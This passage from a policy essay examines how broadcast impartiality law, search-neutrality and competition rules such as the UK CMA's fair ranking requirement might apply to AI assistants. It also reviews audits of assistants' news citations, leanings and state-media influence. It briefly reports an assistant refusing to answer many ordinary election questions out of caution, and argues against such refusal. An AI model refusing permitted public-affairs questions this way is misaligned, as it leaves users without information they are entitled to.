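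In Cheshire's remark, balance exists between channels rather than within each one. The AI equivalent would be a left-wing assistant and a right-wing one, with users free to choose between them. That might work in a divided market where people know which kind they are using, but it fails when nearly everyone relies on the same assistant, which is when balance matters most.

### Which parts fit an assistant?

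The scarcity argument does not apply to AI assistants, because they need no radio frequencies and a new one can launch without forcing an old one to shut down. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but starting a big-city newspaper was expensive in 1974 too, and the justices in *Tornillo* did not accept high costs as a reason to override editors.

An assistant's reach is a better ethical basis for balance, since a gateway that most people use and few check resembles the trustee in *Red Lion*, however it gained its audience. Trust also matters because Ofcom ties the standard to what audiences expect. GB News viewers generally know what kind of channel they have chosen. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant about tariffs has no reason to expect a one-sided answer, so the stricter standard for news is appropriate. If a user asks for the best case for tariffs, the assistant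 can give only that side, as a personal-view programme would. Few people trust chatbots for news so far, and the argument from trust would be stronger if more came to rely on them.

The Fairness Doctrine's first duty, which required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues, is also useful for assistants. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini assistant from answering many questions about elections out of caution about mistakes, even though no balance rule required it. If a company must keep its assistant balanced when it discusses politics but never has to let it discuss politics, refusal is the easiest way to comply. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* predicts that developers will similarly restrict what their models can say to avoid lawsuits. Assistants that are expected to be balanced should therefore also be expected to answer ordinary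 questions about public affairs.

A footnote in *Red Lion* quotes John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, and not only from their own teachers. Because an AI assistant writes every answer itself, it takes the teacher's role when it summarizes both parties' positions in the same mild tone. It can partly answer Mill's objection by quoting committed advocates and linking to what they wrote.

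Balance across a series is the hardest part of the broadcasting rules to apply to an assistant. A television channel can interview the prime minister on Monday and the opposition leader on Tuesday, and the older British statute had rules for announcing the later programmes when the first one aired. A user may ask an assistant one question about tariffs and never return to the subject, so the assistant usually can't rely on a later answer to provide balance, whereas GB News at least had a series in mind.

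A company also cannot treat all its conversations as the series. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether to raise the minimum wage, and the assistant gives 500 of them only the case for it and the other 500 only the case against. The answers balance on average, but nobody has heard both sides. For major controversies, the sensible equivalent of Ofcom's rule is balance within each answer, or at least within each conversation. An assistant with memory could in principle balance its answers to each person over several weeks, but it would then have to keep track of what that person had read about politics.

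### Who would hold the licence, and who would complain?

A broadcasting licence makes one company responsible for everything on the channel, but several companies can shape an assistant's answer. One trains the model, another may build a product on it, a search provider supplies the documents, and a phone maker may decide which assistant opens by default. The best candidate for the licensee's role is the company that offers the product to the public under its own name, because it chooses the model and the search provider and writes the instructions. When someone downloads an open model and runs it on a home computer, there is no such company.

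Even with a clear licensee, the complaints system would be hard to apply to an assistant. More than 500 people could object to the Sunak programme because they could all refer to the same hour of television. An assistant's users each get their own answers, and a user who asks again may get a different one. Complaining would be even harder for people whom an assistant treats unfairly. The FCC's later rules required a station that attacked someone to notify them within a week and offer them time to reply. If an assistant had made Hargis's accusations against Cook in 10,000 separate conversations, Cook might never have found out, and telling him would have meant disclosing what users had discussed in private.

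Regulators would have to judge the assistant's general behaviour with large sets of test questions and treat individual complaints as clues about what to test. They would also have to work much faster than Ofcom and the courts did with GB News, since a company may replace its model several times in three years.

### The free-speech objection to balance by law

A U.S. law requiring assistants to be balanced would probably fail in court. In the leading case, *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered laws from Texas and Florida. The Texas law barred large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Its supporters said the companies were silencing conservatives.

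The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority said that choosing and ordering other people's posts for a feed such as Facebook's is protected expression, much like editing a newspaper's opinion page. It added that a state may not change a private speaker's choices to create a better balance of views. Justice Thomas objected that this discussion was unnecessary to the decision, but it is the clearest sign of how the Court would view a Fairness Doctrine for the internet.

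An assistant goes further than a feed because it writes the words as well as selecting the sources. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. The argument is weaker where no person has made the choice. The majority in *Moody* did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett asked whether owners who leave a decision to an AI model have expressed anything themselves. On that reasoning, a company with detailed written rules for political answers would have a stronger claim to protection than one that had never thought about the matter. The law might then make companies that already take care over balance harder to regulate than those that do not.

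Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge declined to hold that the output is protected speech but allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it (Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*). The case settled without a final answer (Lyons, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, 2026). In August 2026 another federal court refused requests from several technology companies in a dispute over a California law on personalized feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the judge for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. If other courts adopt that distinction, answers that an assistant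 tailors to each user could be easier to regulate than answers that follow one editorial policy.

Legal Theory Blog's *Norton on Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution* (2026) presents an essay on free-speech rules that depend on the speaker's state of mind. These rules are hard to apply if nobody can identify a human speaker.

The practical case against compelled balance applies whether or not a model can speak. The EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without constitutional protection the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* adds that the government could allow only answers that recognize two genders. Both appeal to the public's right to receive information, the same interest that justified regulation in *Red Lion*. Officials enforcing a balance rule would have to decide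 what counts as balanced, and if an assistant were the main gateway to news, their decision would affect what nearly everyone reads.

Other kinds of law are more likely than balance rules to survive in court. The majority in *Moody* named competition law as a legitimate way to protect access to many sources. It also noted that an earlier rule requiring cable companies to carry local stations had survived because it aimed to keep those stations in business, not to change the mix of opinions. Courts apply a different test to disclosure requirements, as Just Security points out, and can uphold them if they do not unduly burden expression.

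Britain has more room to legislate, but the 2003 Act's impartiality duty covers television and radio, so Parliament would have to extend it to assistants. The government's current proposals concern prominence rather than impartiality. *Watch this space* (2026), a consultation by the culture ministry (DCMS), suggests requiring social media companies to make trustworthy news easy to find. In both countries, a company can adopt due impartiality voluntarily, and some AI developers have already written their own balance norms.

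## What do the arguments over search neutrality offer an AI assistant?

Competition law is one of the options the U.S. Supreme Court left open in *Moody*, and European regulators have applied it to Google Search since 2010. The dispute has mostly been about why Google ranks one site above another, and much less about whether the results are politically balanced. A company's reasons for choosing sources matter for AI assistants too, because the company may also sell advertising, pay some publishers and own services that compete with others.

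### From Foundem to Google Shopping

Adam and Shivaun Raff, a British couple, ran a price-comparison site called Foundem. In June 2006 it almost disappeared from Google's results, which the Raffs blamed on an automatic penalty. In a *New York Times* article in December 2009, Adam Raff called for "search neutrality", meaning that results should be "comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance". Foundem had already complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law.

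In *Federal Search Commission?* (2008), Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale argued that search engines could bury a site without explanation and that a public body should be able to check for abuse. They suggested that officials examine the ranking formula in confidence, because spammers would exploit a published one. Pasquale had earlier proposed that people harmed by a search result should be able to attach a link to their reply. His proposal was milder than the Florida law in *Tornillo* because it would not change the ranking.

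The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. It found that Google placed its own shopping service in an illustrated box at or near the top of the page, while its algorithms pushed rival comparison sites down. The best-placed rival appeared on average on the fourth page of results, and the first page received about 95% of clicks. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 10 September 2024, eight years after Foundem closed.

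The final judgment is narrower than Raff's principle. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company does not break the law merely by favoring its own products over its competitors'. Google's conduct was unlawful because of the combination of its dominance, the importance of search traffic to its rivals, and rules that could demote those rivals but never its own service. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission closed a similar investigation in 2013 after concluding that Google could plausibly justify the changes as improvements for users.

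Google's response to the fine shows how a company can treat rivals equally without giving users better results. Google let other comparison services bid for places in the shopping box on the same terms as its own service. If a news gateway sold places this way, every newspaper could bid on equal terms, but the top story would come from the highest bidder.

### Grimmelmann's objection, and what survives it

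James Grimmelmann, an American law professor, attacked the whole idea in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010). A search engine exists to treat websites unequally, because users want a few good pages out of billions. Which pages are good depends on what the user is trying to do, and the engine has to infer that from a few words. Someone who searches for "tariffs food prices" may be a shopper, a student or an importer, and each would be best served by a different list. So there is no neutral ranking to measure Google's bias against. A site owner who complains of lost traffic assumes the site deserved that traffic, and any change to the ranking will hurt somebody.

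This defeats Raff's principle if the principle means that one correct order exists, but it does not defeat rules about why a search engine ranks results as it does. Two honest editors could rank the coverage of tariffs differently, but neither should put a newspaper last because it cancelled an advertising contract. Grimmelmann came close to this position himself in *Speech Engines* (2014), which compares a search engine to an adviser. He argued that a search engine's view of relevance is subjective, but that it deceives its users if it knowingly gives them results it considers worse for them.

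One way to apply the idea is to keep the question and the documents the same, change only the business relationship with a source, and see whether the ranking changes. If a source moves up because its owner bought an advertisement, or down because its owner sued, the change doesn't help the reader. The test therefore rules out both paid ranking and retaliation. In 2002, American regulators adopted a weaker version of the ban on paid ranking when they told search companies to label paid results clearly.

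Self-preference is harder to judge because a company's own product is sometimes the best answer. A user who types an address probably wants a map, and Google has a good one. A ban on self-preference therefore has to apply to the criteria for ranking results. Google may put its own map first if a rival's equally useful map could have ranked first under the same criteria.

### The fair ranking requirement, clause by clause

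Britain has turned these bans into detailed rules. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, a legal designation for companies with substantial and entrenched market power. More than 90% of online searches in the UK go through Google, according to Press Gazette's *Google Search AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation*. The CMA can use the designation to impose "conduct requirements", and it set out the one on fair ranking in its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 17 June 2026.

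Clauses 2 and 3 apply the requirement to organic (unpaid) results that Google shows to people in the UK. It covers the ordinary list of links and the sources within AI Overviews, the summaries above the list, and AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search. It also governs how high Google places these two AI features relative to ordinary results. It does not cover paid results, and the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* confirm that Google remains free to decide how much of the page to give them. Google could therefore rank a newspaper fairly and still push it out of sight beneath advertisements. The consumer group Which? (2026) wanted fair ranking across the whole results page.

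Clause 4 contains the central duty, to apply "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". Google may not consider whether a publisher

- advertises on Google,
- has other commercial or contractual arrangements with it,
- has kept its content out of Google's AI features or its services outside search, or
- has exercised contractual or statutory rights against Google.

Google must also judge its own products by the criteria it applies to equivalent products from other companies. For example, it may fill its flights box entirely with its own data, but it must decide where to put the box by the same criteria it uses to place everything else.

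Some companies asked the CMA to define "objective" and tie it to standards outsiders could verify. The CMA declined in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) because it considered the ordinary meaning clear enough. Its examples of proper criteria are relevance, quality and the user's context, and applying them still requires the judgment that Grimmelmann described. Clause 4 offers little help to a local newspaper that believes Google undervalues local reporting, unless the newspaper can point to one of the forbidden reasons or to favouritism towards Google's own products.

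Under clause 5, Google can depart from equal treatment of its own products while it tests a new feature, but only as far as strictly necessary and normally for no more than six months. Google wanted the exemption to cover improvements to existing features too, but the CMA agreed only to consider requests for material improvements.

Clause 6 requires Google to explain publicly how it ranks results and to warn publishers of important changes. Google must give at least 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can act on, such as a new policy against sites that hijack the browser's back button. It must give at least 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. The CMA's example is a February 2026 update that changed how Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, selects locally relevant content. Some publishers had asked for three to six months' notice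 of major changes. Google can withhold details that would help people manipulate results.

The words "can explain" could matter a great deal as AI does more of the ranking. Suppose Google retrains a model and it starts to cite different newspapers for reasons its engineers do not understand. If publishers could do nothing to adapt, the notice duty would apparently not apply, even though the change might have a larger effect than any written policy.

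Clauses 7 to 9 deal with complaints. Publishers can tell Google that an important change is distorting a UK market, and if at least 50 do so within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the CMA. If Google's staff penalize a site by hand, Google should normally answer a request for reconsideration within 14 business days. Sites that staff remove from the index can use a separate dispute process. These channels would have done little for Foundem. The market feedback process excludes complaints that are only about one site's position relative to another's, and the Raffs believed that an automatic system had penalized them. A site in that position would have to persuade the CMA that Google had broken clause 4.

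To do that, someone would need to see why Google ranked the site as it did. The CMA considered an independent audit at the start, which several publishers supported, but settled for an implementation plan from Google. Google must then report to the CMA every six months in the first year and normally once a year after that. The detailed version is confidential, much as Bracha and Pasquale recommended, but Google writes it itself.

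The requirement takes effect on 17 December 2026, six months after the notice, and can run until October 2030.

### What the publisher requirement adds

The fair ranking rules protect a publisher that wants to appear in Google's results. A second CMA notice, the *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 3 June 2026, lets publishers stay in those results while stopping Google from using pages collected for search in AI training or grounding, which means using retrieved documents to write and check an answer. Google may not rank publishers lower in ordinary search for doing so. It must also tell them how often people see and click their content in AI search features. In those features, it must take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately and give readers a clear way to reach them.

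Six months from that notice was 3 December 2026. Three days before that date, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* (Dobler, 2026) still gave it as the start of the click data. The deadline for the control for individual pages is March 2027. Google plans to offer its opt-out worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

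An opt-out has limited value to a newspaper that would lose too much by using it. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) reports that some respondents considered AI Overviews too prominent to leave. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can answer from another. The CMA still believes the opt-out will strengthen publishers' bargaining position. In January it planned to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for their content, but in June it said it could act earlier. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objected in *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) that the proposed package did not address the causes of Google's market power.

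Only part of this reaches the standalone Gemini assistant.

| Duty on Google in the UK | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rank sources without favouritism | Yes | No |
| Give notice of important ranking changes | Yes | No |
| Let publishers withhold content from training and grounding | Yes, including by folder or page | Yes, but not necessarily by folder or page |
| Explain how it uses publishers' content | Yes | Yes |
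| Report views and clicks to publishers | Yes | No |
| Credit sources clearly and give access to them | Yes | No |
| Not demote publishers in ordinary search for opting out | Yes | Yes |

Someone in Manchester who asks AI Mode about tariffs will therefore have legal protection against favouritism in the choice of sources, which they lack when they ask Gemini. Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations* explains that the CMA considered Gemini a "user" of Google Search rather than part of it, because search results are only one of many inputs to its answers. The CMA also found that very few people used Gemini in much the same way as a search engine. The owner of the *Daily Mail* objected that Google was using Gemini to extend its dominance from search to AI.

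The CMA has kept the exclusion under review. If Gemini became a main gateway to news, the argument that its use is low would no longer hold, and the case for applying the ranking duties to it would be strong. For another purpose, the CMA already treats assistants as alternatives to search. Business Quarter's *CMA widens Google search choice proposals* (2026) reports that the regulator wants qualifying assistants to appear among the options when people choose a search service on Android phones or in Chrome. The duties in the table bind only Google, so none of them applies to ChatGPT or Claude.

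### Advertising inside answers

A search engine can put paid and unpaid links in separate boxes. An assistant writes continuous prose, so a sponsor's message could appear in the middle of a sentence with nothing to mark it. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 179 people, some of whom used a chatbot that worked product promotions into its answers. Many did not notice the advertising. Participants also tended to prefer the answers that contained it, so users' satisfaction is a poor safeguard against such advertising.

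The leading companies have set their own policies on advertising, which differ and which they can change. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answer, not show them near sensitive subjects such as politics, and not let advertisers influence what ChatGPT wrote. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would carry no advertising. Google has sold advertisements in AI Overviews since 2024, but said in January 2026 that it had no plans for them in the Gemini app. Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to select advertisements on Facebook and Instagram since December 2025, though not in the EU or Britain.

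OpenAI's promise is the right one for a news gateway, but outsiders can't tell from a label on the advertisement whether the company keeps it. If a supermarket chain bought advertising beside questions about grocery bills, and the company tuned the model to increase advertising revenue, the model might gradually become less likely to mention supermarket profits, even though nobody ordered this. Outsiders could look for such an effect by asking the same questions many times with advertising switched on and off. Comparing a free account with a paid one would be a poor substitute, because the two may use different models.

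The British exclusion of paid results would also leave a large gap if lawmakers copied it in rules for assistants. It makes sense only where readers can see which part is paid for. The equivalent rule for an assistant should be that payment never affects the text of an answer or the sources behind it, and that any advertisement stays outside the answer.

### Licensing deals with publishers

Licensing is a less obvious way for money to influence an answer, because the assistant's developer pays the source. OpenAI has signed agreements with publishers including the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, News Corp, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*. *Adweek* reported in May 2024 that, according to a leaked presentation, OpenAI offered partners "priority placement" in conversations. A company that ranked sources this way would break the ban on commercial favouritism as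 plainly as a search engine that sold its top result.

The evidence on whether deals change citations is limited. The British think tank IPPR reported in early 2026 that ChatGPT used the *Guardian* as a source in nearly six in ten of its answers to a set of news questions. The deal may have contributed, but the *Guardian* is also a large, free website, and some of its competitors block OpenAI's crawlers. A deal doesn't guarantee accurate citation either. Columbia University's Tow Center tested eight AI search tools in 2025 and found that they misidentified articles even from publishers that had agreements with the tools' developers.

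A better test would follow outlets over time. Suppose a newspaper's share of an assistant's citations rises from 4% to 7% after it signs a deal, while the share of similar newspapers without deals rises from 4% to 6%. About one of the three percentage points might be due to the deal. Even that point might not reflect favouritism, because a deal may let the assistant read articles behind a paywall, and a full article is more useful to it than a headline. Researchers could separate the effect of access from favouritism by repeating the comparison with stories that every outlet had published free of charge.

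Access bought through licensing still affects what the public reads. A local paper that nobody has offered a deal may be missing from answers about its own town, even if the assistant fairly ranks everything it can open. A main gateway should therefore ignore deals when it ranks the documents available to it, publish a list of its partners, and tell users when it could not read an important report. The British rule already forbids favouring partners when ranking sources in AI Overviews. When respondents asked the CMA to name AI licensing deals in the rule, it replied that clause 4 covered them.

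### The developer's own products and critics

Assistants give their developers new ways to favor their own services. Gemini can direct people to YouTube, which Google owns, and xAI's Grok draws on posts from X, which has the same owner. A video or a post may be the best source for what a politician said this morning. As with search, the test is whether the assistant would have chosen the same video or post if another company had hosted it.

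Shopping is an early example of commercial ties affecting an assistant's rankings. When OpenAI introduced purchases within ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged shops a fee on each sale. It said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT recommended. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they accepted payment through ChatGPT. OpenAI could defend this as a convenience for buyers, much as Google defended its shopping box.

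For news, the more serious conflict of interest arises when the story is about the developer. Users will ask ChatGPT about lawsuits against OpenAI and ask Gemini about fines against Google. An assistant should choose sources for those answers as it would for a story about a competitor, and testers can check this by asking matching questions about both companies. The ban on retaliation also protects reporting on the developer. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and a fair assistant would not rank the paper lower for that. But the paper's absence from an answer would prove little, because the *Times* has also blocked OpenAI's crawler.

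## Which news sources do AI assistants choose today?

AI companies say little about how their assistants choose sources, so researchers ask the assistants many questions and count the outlets in the answers. These audits cover the sources a user sees, not the documents an assistant retrieved and left out, and most tested models that companies have since replaced. The audits consistently show that assistants select different sources than search engines do. Their results seem to conflict on whether the selection is narrower, though much of the difference comes from what each team counted.

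### How concentrated are the citations?

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, October 2026) compares citations by seven AI systems with readers' visits to news sites in 77 countries. The main data cover five of the systems and come from Ahrefs, a marketing company that records which sites the systems cite when they answer common questions taken from Google.

Carragher measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to assess mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each outlet's percentage share, $\sum s_i^2$, so it reaches 10,000 when one outlet has a 100% share. Four outlets with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized outlets that would be just as concentrated, here about 3.3.

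The table's last column applies each system's typical ratio to an imaginary country whose news traffic is as concentrated as it would be if five outlets shared it equally.

| AI system | Citation index divided by traffic index (median country) | Countries where citations were more concentrated than traffic | Equal outlets, if traffic matched five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 65 of 76 | 2.4 |
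| Copilot | 1.60 | 59 of 76 | 3.1 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 60 of 76 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 61 of 76 | 3.7 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 51 of 76 | 4.1 |

The gap shrinks when outlets with the same owner count as one, but it remains for all five systems. Part of it may be unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources. Ahrefs also asks its questions in English, with an emphasis on the United States, so the figures for a country like Turkey are probably a better guide to what an English-speaking outsider would see than to what a local would see.

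The systems also favor similar outlets. The median correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets was 0.65, and Carragher calculates that it would be about 0.26 if all they shared was a tendency to cite popular sites. Someone who checks ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's may therefore be relying on the same newspapers twice.

Carragher compares the effect with that of a recent merger. In October 2026 Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner and raised the concentration of US news traffic by an estimated 9.9%. If all unpaid search traffic passed through Google AI Overviews and readers followed its citations, concentration would rise by 33.3%. The second figure is hypothetical because nobody has yet shown that traffic follows citations.

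Minici and colleagues found a similar narrowing in a smaller test. For a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, which produced 504 answers. Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o-Mini. The gap between Gemini and Google News was small enough that it could be due to chance.

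A larger study seems to contradict both. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared the responses of six AI search products, Google and Bing to 55,936 queries. The AI products spread their citations slightly more evenly across websites than the two search engines, and 37% of the sites appeared only in AI answers. But an AI answer cited 4.3 pages on average, while a first page of search results listed 10.3. Grok cited no websites in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%.

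Zhang and colleagues counted websites of every kind, and most of their queries concerned entertainment, society or sport. They also added up citations across all queries. An assistant that cites a different three sites in each answer would look diverse over 50,000 queries, but someone who asks it one question about tariffs would see only three sites.

### Political leaning and credibility

Zhang and colleagues judged the quality of these sites using Media Bias/Fact Check, an American service that rates news outlets for political leaning and factual reliability. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), the average cited site was left of centre for all eight products, including Google and Bing. A noticeable share of the sites Gemini cited, 6.4%, scored below −5.

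The AI products did no better than the search engines on credibility. Bing scored highest and Gemini lowest, but we can learn little about news from either result. Bing led largely because it cited two sites that the rating service scores highly: its own bing.com (28% of its cited sites) and cambridge.org (9%). Gemini took 41% of its citations from Wikipedia, which the service places slightly below the midpoint for reliability. Someone who trusts Wikipedia more would give Gemini a higher score.

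In the test by Minici and colleagues, GPT-4o-Mini and Claude cited more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, while Gemini leaned slightly further left. Earlier audits found that Google's choice of news outlets leans left, so GPT-4o-Mini and Claude could still be centrist or left-leaning. Claude also drew more on official bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. This gives readers the original statement, but without a journalist to question it.

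The reliability results depended on who rated the outlets. According to Media Bias/Fact Check, GPT-4o-Mini's outlets were more factual than those on Google News, and Claude's were slightly less factual. When rated by Wikipedia editors' list of reliable sources, all three models' outlets were more reliable than those on Google News.

### Why leaning scores are a weak measure of slant

A leaning score describes an outlet's output as a whole, but an answer may use a single article or number from it. If an assistant takes the official rise in food prices from a left-leaning newspaper and reports it accurately, the citation counts as left-leaning even though the answer isn't. An assistant could also cite only Reuters, pick only the facts that help the government, and still receive a nearly neutral score.

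Averaging outlets' scores is also a problematic way to measure neutrality. Zhang and colleagues called an answer neutral if the scores of its cited outlets averaged zero, and only 16% of Grok's answers were neutral, the lowest share. By that standard, an answer that cites one far-left and one far-right site is neutral, while one that relies on a single news agency with a score of −0.5 is not. About half the ratings were broad categories without a number, so the researchers used the category's average. This matters little when comparing far-left and far-right sites, but it can easily determine whether an answer's average is zero.

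The scores also miss answers that cite nothing, and sites that nobody has rated.

Judging the answers themselves avoids some of this. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. That figure combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often source selection failed.

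### The missing BBC

*Revealed* (2026), by the think tank IPPR, put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Overviews and analysed more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most popular and most trusted news source. Perplexity used it in 36% of its answers and AI Overviews in 52.5%, though Google produced an overview for only 61 of the queries.

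The test had only 100 queries, but a result of zero still makes a true share above about 3% unlikely. Use of the other news outlets also varied widely. The *Guardian* led on both ChatGPT (58% of answers) and Gemini (53%). ChatGPT cited the *Telegraph* in 4% of its answers, GB News in 3%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none.

On a leaning score, this would look like a preference for the left, and a model's preferences may well have contributed. But an outlet can also be missing because it refused access, because the search provider ranked it low, or because of what the model learned in training, and these causes call for different remedies.

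### Publisher blocking and licensing

The BBC is partly responsible for its own absence. IPPR notes that the BBC has tried to block AI companies from its content and in 2025 threatened Perplexity with legal action for using it without permission. ChatGPT appears to have followed the BBC's restrictions, so its users got no BBC reporting, but Perplexity's users did.

Google's two products probably differed for a similar reason. Publishers could opt out of Gemini through a separate setting, but they could hardly opt out of AI Overviews without damaging their place in ordinary search results. The British publisher requirement of June 2026 lets them do that, so the BBC could disappear from AI Overviews as well.

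When news sites block AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages), they may lower the quality of the sources left for assistants. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block these crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Allaham and Diakopoulos also put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Detection software classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-written. Such software makes mistakes, and AI-written text can be accurate, but an assistant that cites it may be presenting another model's summary as independent evidence.

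Licensing deals, by contrast, seem to go with greater visibility. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets that had publicly announced partnerships with OpenAI. GPT-4o-Mini ranked these outlets higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its results. This is the best evidence so far of a link between deals and visibility, but it doesn't show whether the model favours partners or has better access to their content. A deal evidently doesn't guarantee visibility either. The *Guardian* announced its partnership in February 2025, but three months later it still appeared less in the models' lists than on Google News.

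### The search index

An assistant's choice of sources depends partly on the search engine it uses. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when an AI product and a search engine returned the same site, that site was the search engine's top result in 23% of cases for Bing and 15% for Google. ChatGPT's spread of citations differed significantly from Google's but not from Bing's, which fits its use of Bing.

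The index only partly explains which sites AI products choose, since an AI answer and a results page for the same query typically shared fewer than 40% of their sites. Rewritten queries probably account for some of the difference. The AI products also favoured pages with simpler language and a clearer structure, which publishers can deliberately provide.

AI assistants sometimes handle propaganda better than search engines do. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often, though AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search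 results did. An assistant can cite a propaganda site to correct it, which is another reason not to judge an answer by its list of sources.

### Training data

Training data can influence an answer even when the assistant cites nothing. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence for government-controlled media in six linked studies. They found text from China's state-coordinated media in open collections of training text, trained models on such text to test its effect, and questioned commercial models. They report that the commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

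The pattern extends beyond China. *State media control influences large language models* also compares 37 countries and finds that models favour governments more when people ask in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Readers of such an answer can't notice the influence, because the model learned the wording from a state newspaper during training and the answer names no source.

The commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of its co-authors, has since repeated part of the work with current models. When given the first half of a typical state-media phrase, the newer models supply the second half substantially more often than the older ones did. They have therefore memorized more of this material, but this does not prove that their answers favour governments more.

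Language affects citations too. Carragher found that when people in 16 countries asked questions in their national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. This gap arose because commercial outlets received about 40% fewer citations than their traffic would predict, while state outlets received about as many as predicted. Russia and China account for most of the effect. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English.

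The search index may explain this better than training does, because a query in Russian mostly retrieves Russian pages. Either way, an English-only audit would miss it. Minici and colleagues worked only in English, and Zhang and colleagues drew most of their queries from American search trends.

### Preferences inside the model

When several articles are available, a model may choose one by its outlet. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in February 2026 on 12 models from six developers. The researchers showed a model two news stories with the same meaning, labelled them with different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would favour neither outlet, but the larger models clearly preferred some outlets, and their rankings largely agreed.

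The researchers then tested the models on real news from AllSides, a website that collects articles on the same event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. For 3,855 events, each model read all three articles and had to choose one. The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown, or swapped between articles.

When outlet names were hidden, models already tended not to choose the right-leaning article, and showing the names strengthened that tendency in most of the larger models. When the names were swapped, models still chose right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The name often influenced the choice more than the text did, so the number of citations to left-leaning outlets can be a poor guide to the views in the cited articles.

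Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. A company that wants to change this behaviour will probably need more than a sentence in the model's instructions.

Khan and colleagues don't claim that such preferences are always bad. An editor also trusts a news agency more than an unknown blog, usually with good reason. But a model that relies on names is vulnerable to impostors. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% when given its handle on the social network X. The model evidently failed to connect the two, and it might also mistake a false name for a trusted one that it resembles. The models in these tests were mostly small, and none runs a leading assistant today, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown.

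A model's preferences alone don't determine what users see, either. Most of the larger models in this experiment preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, yet two of the three that Minici and colleagues tested cited more right-leaning outlets than Google News did. Different models and baselines may explain the discrepancy. Access may also explain it, since a model can't choose the *New York Times* if its search tool never retrieves the paper's articles.

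### Imitation local news in the 2026 midterms

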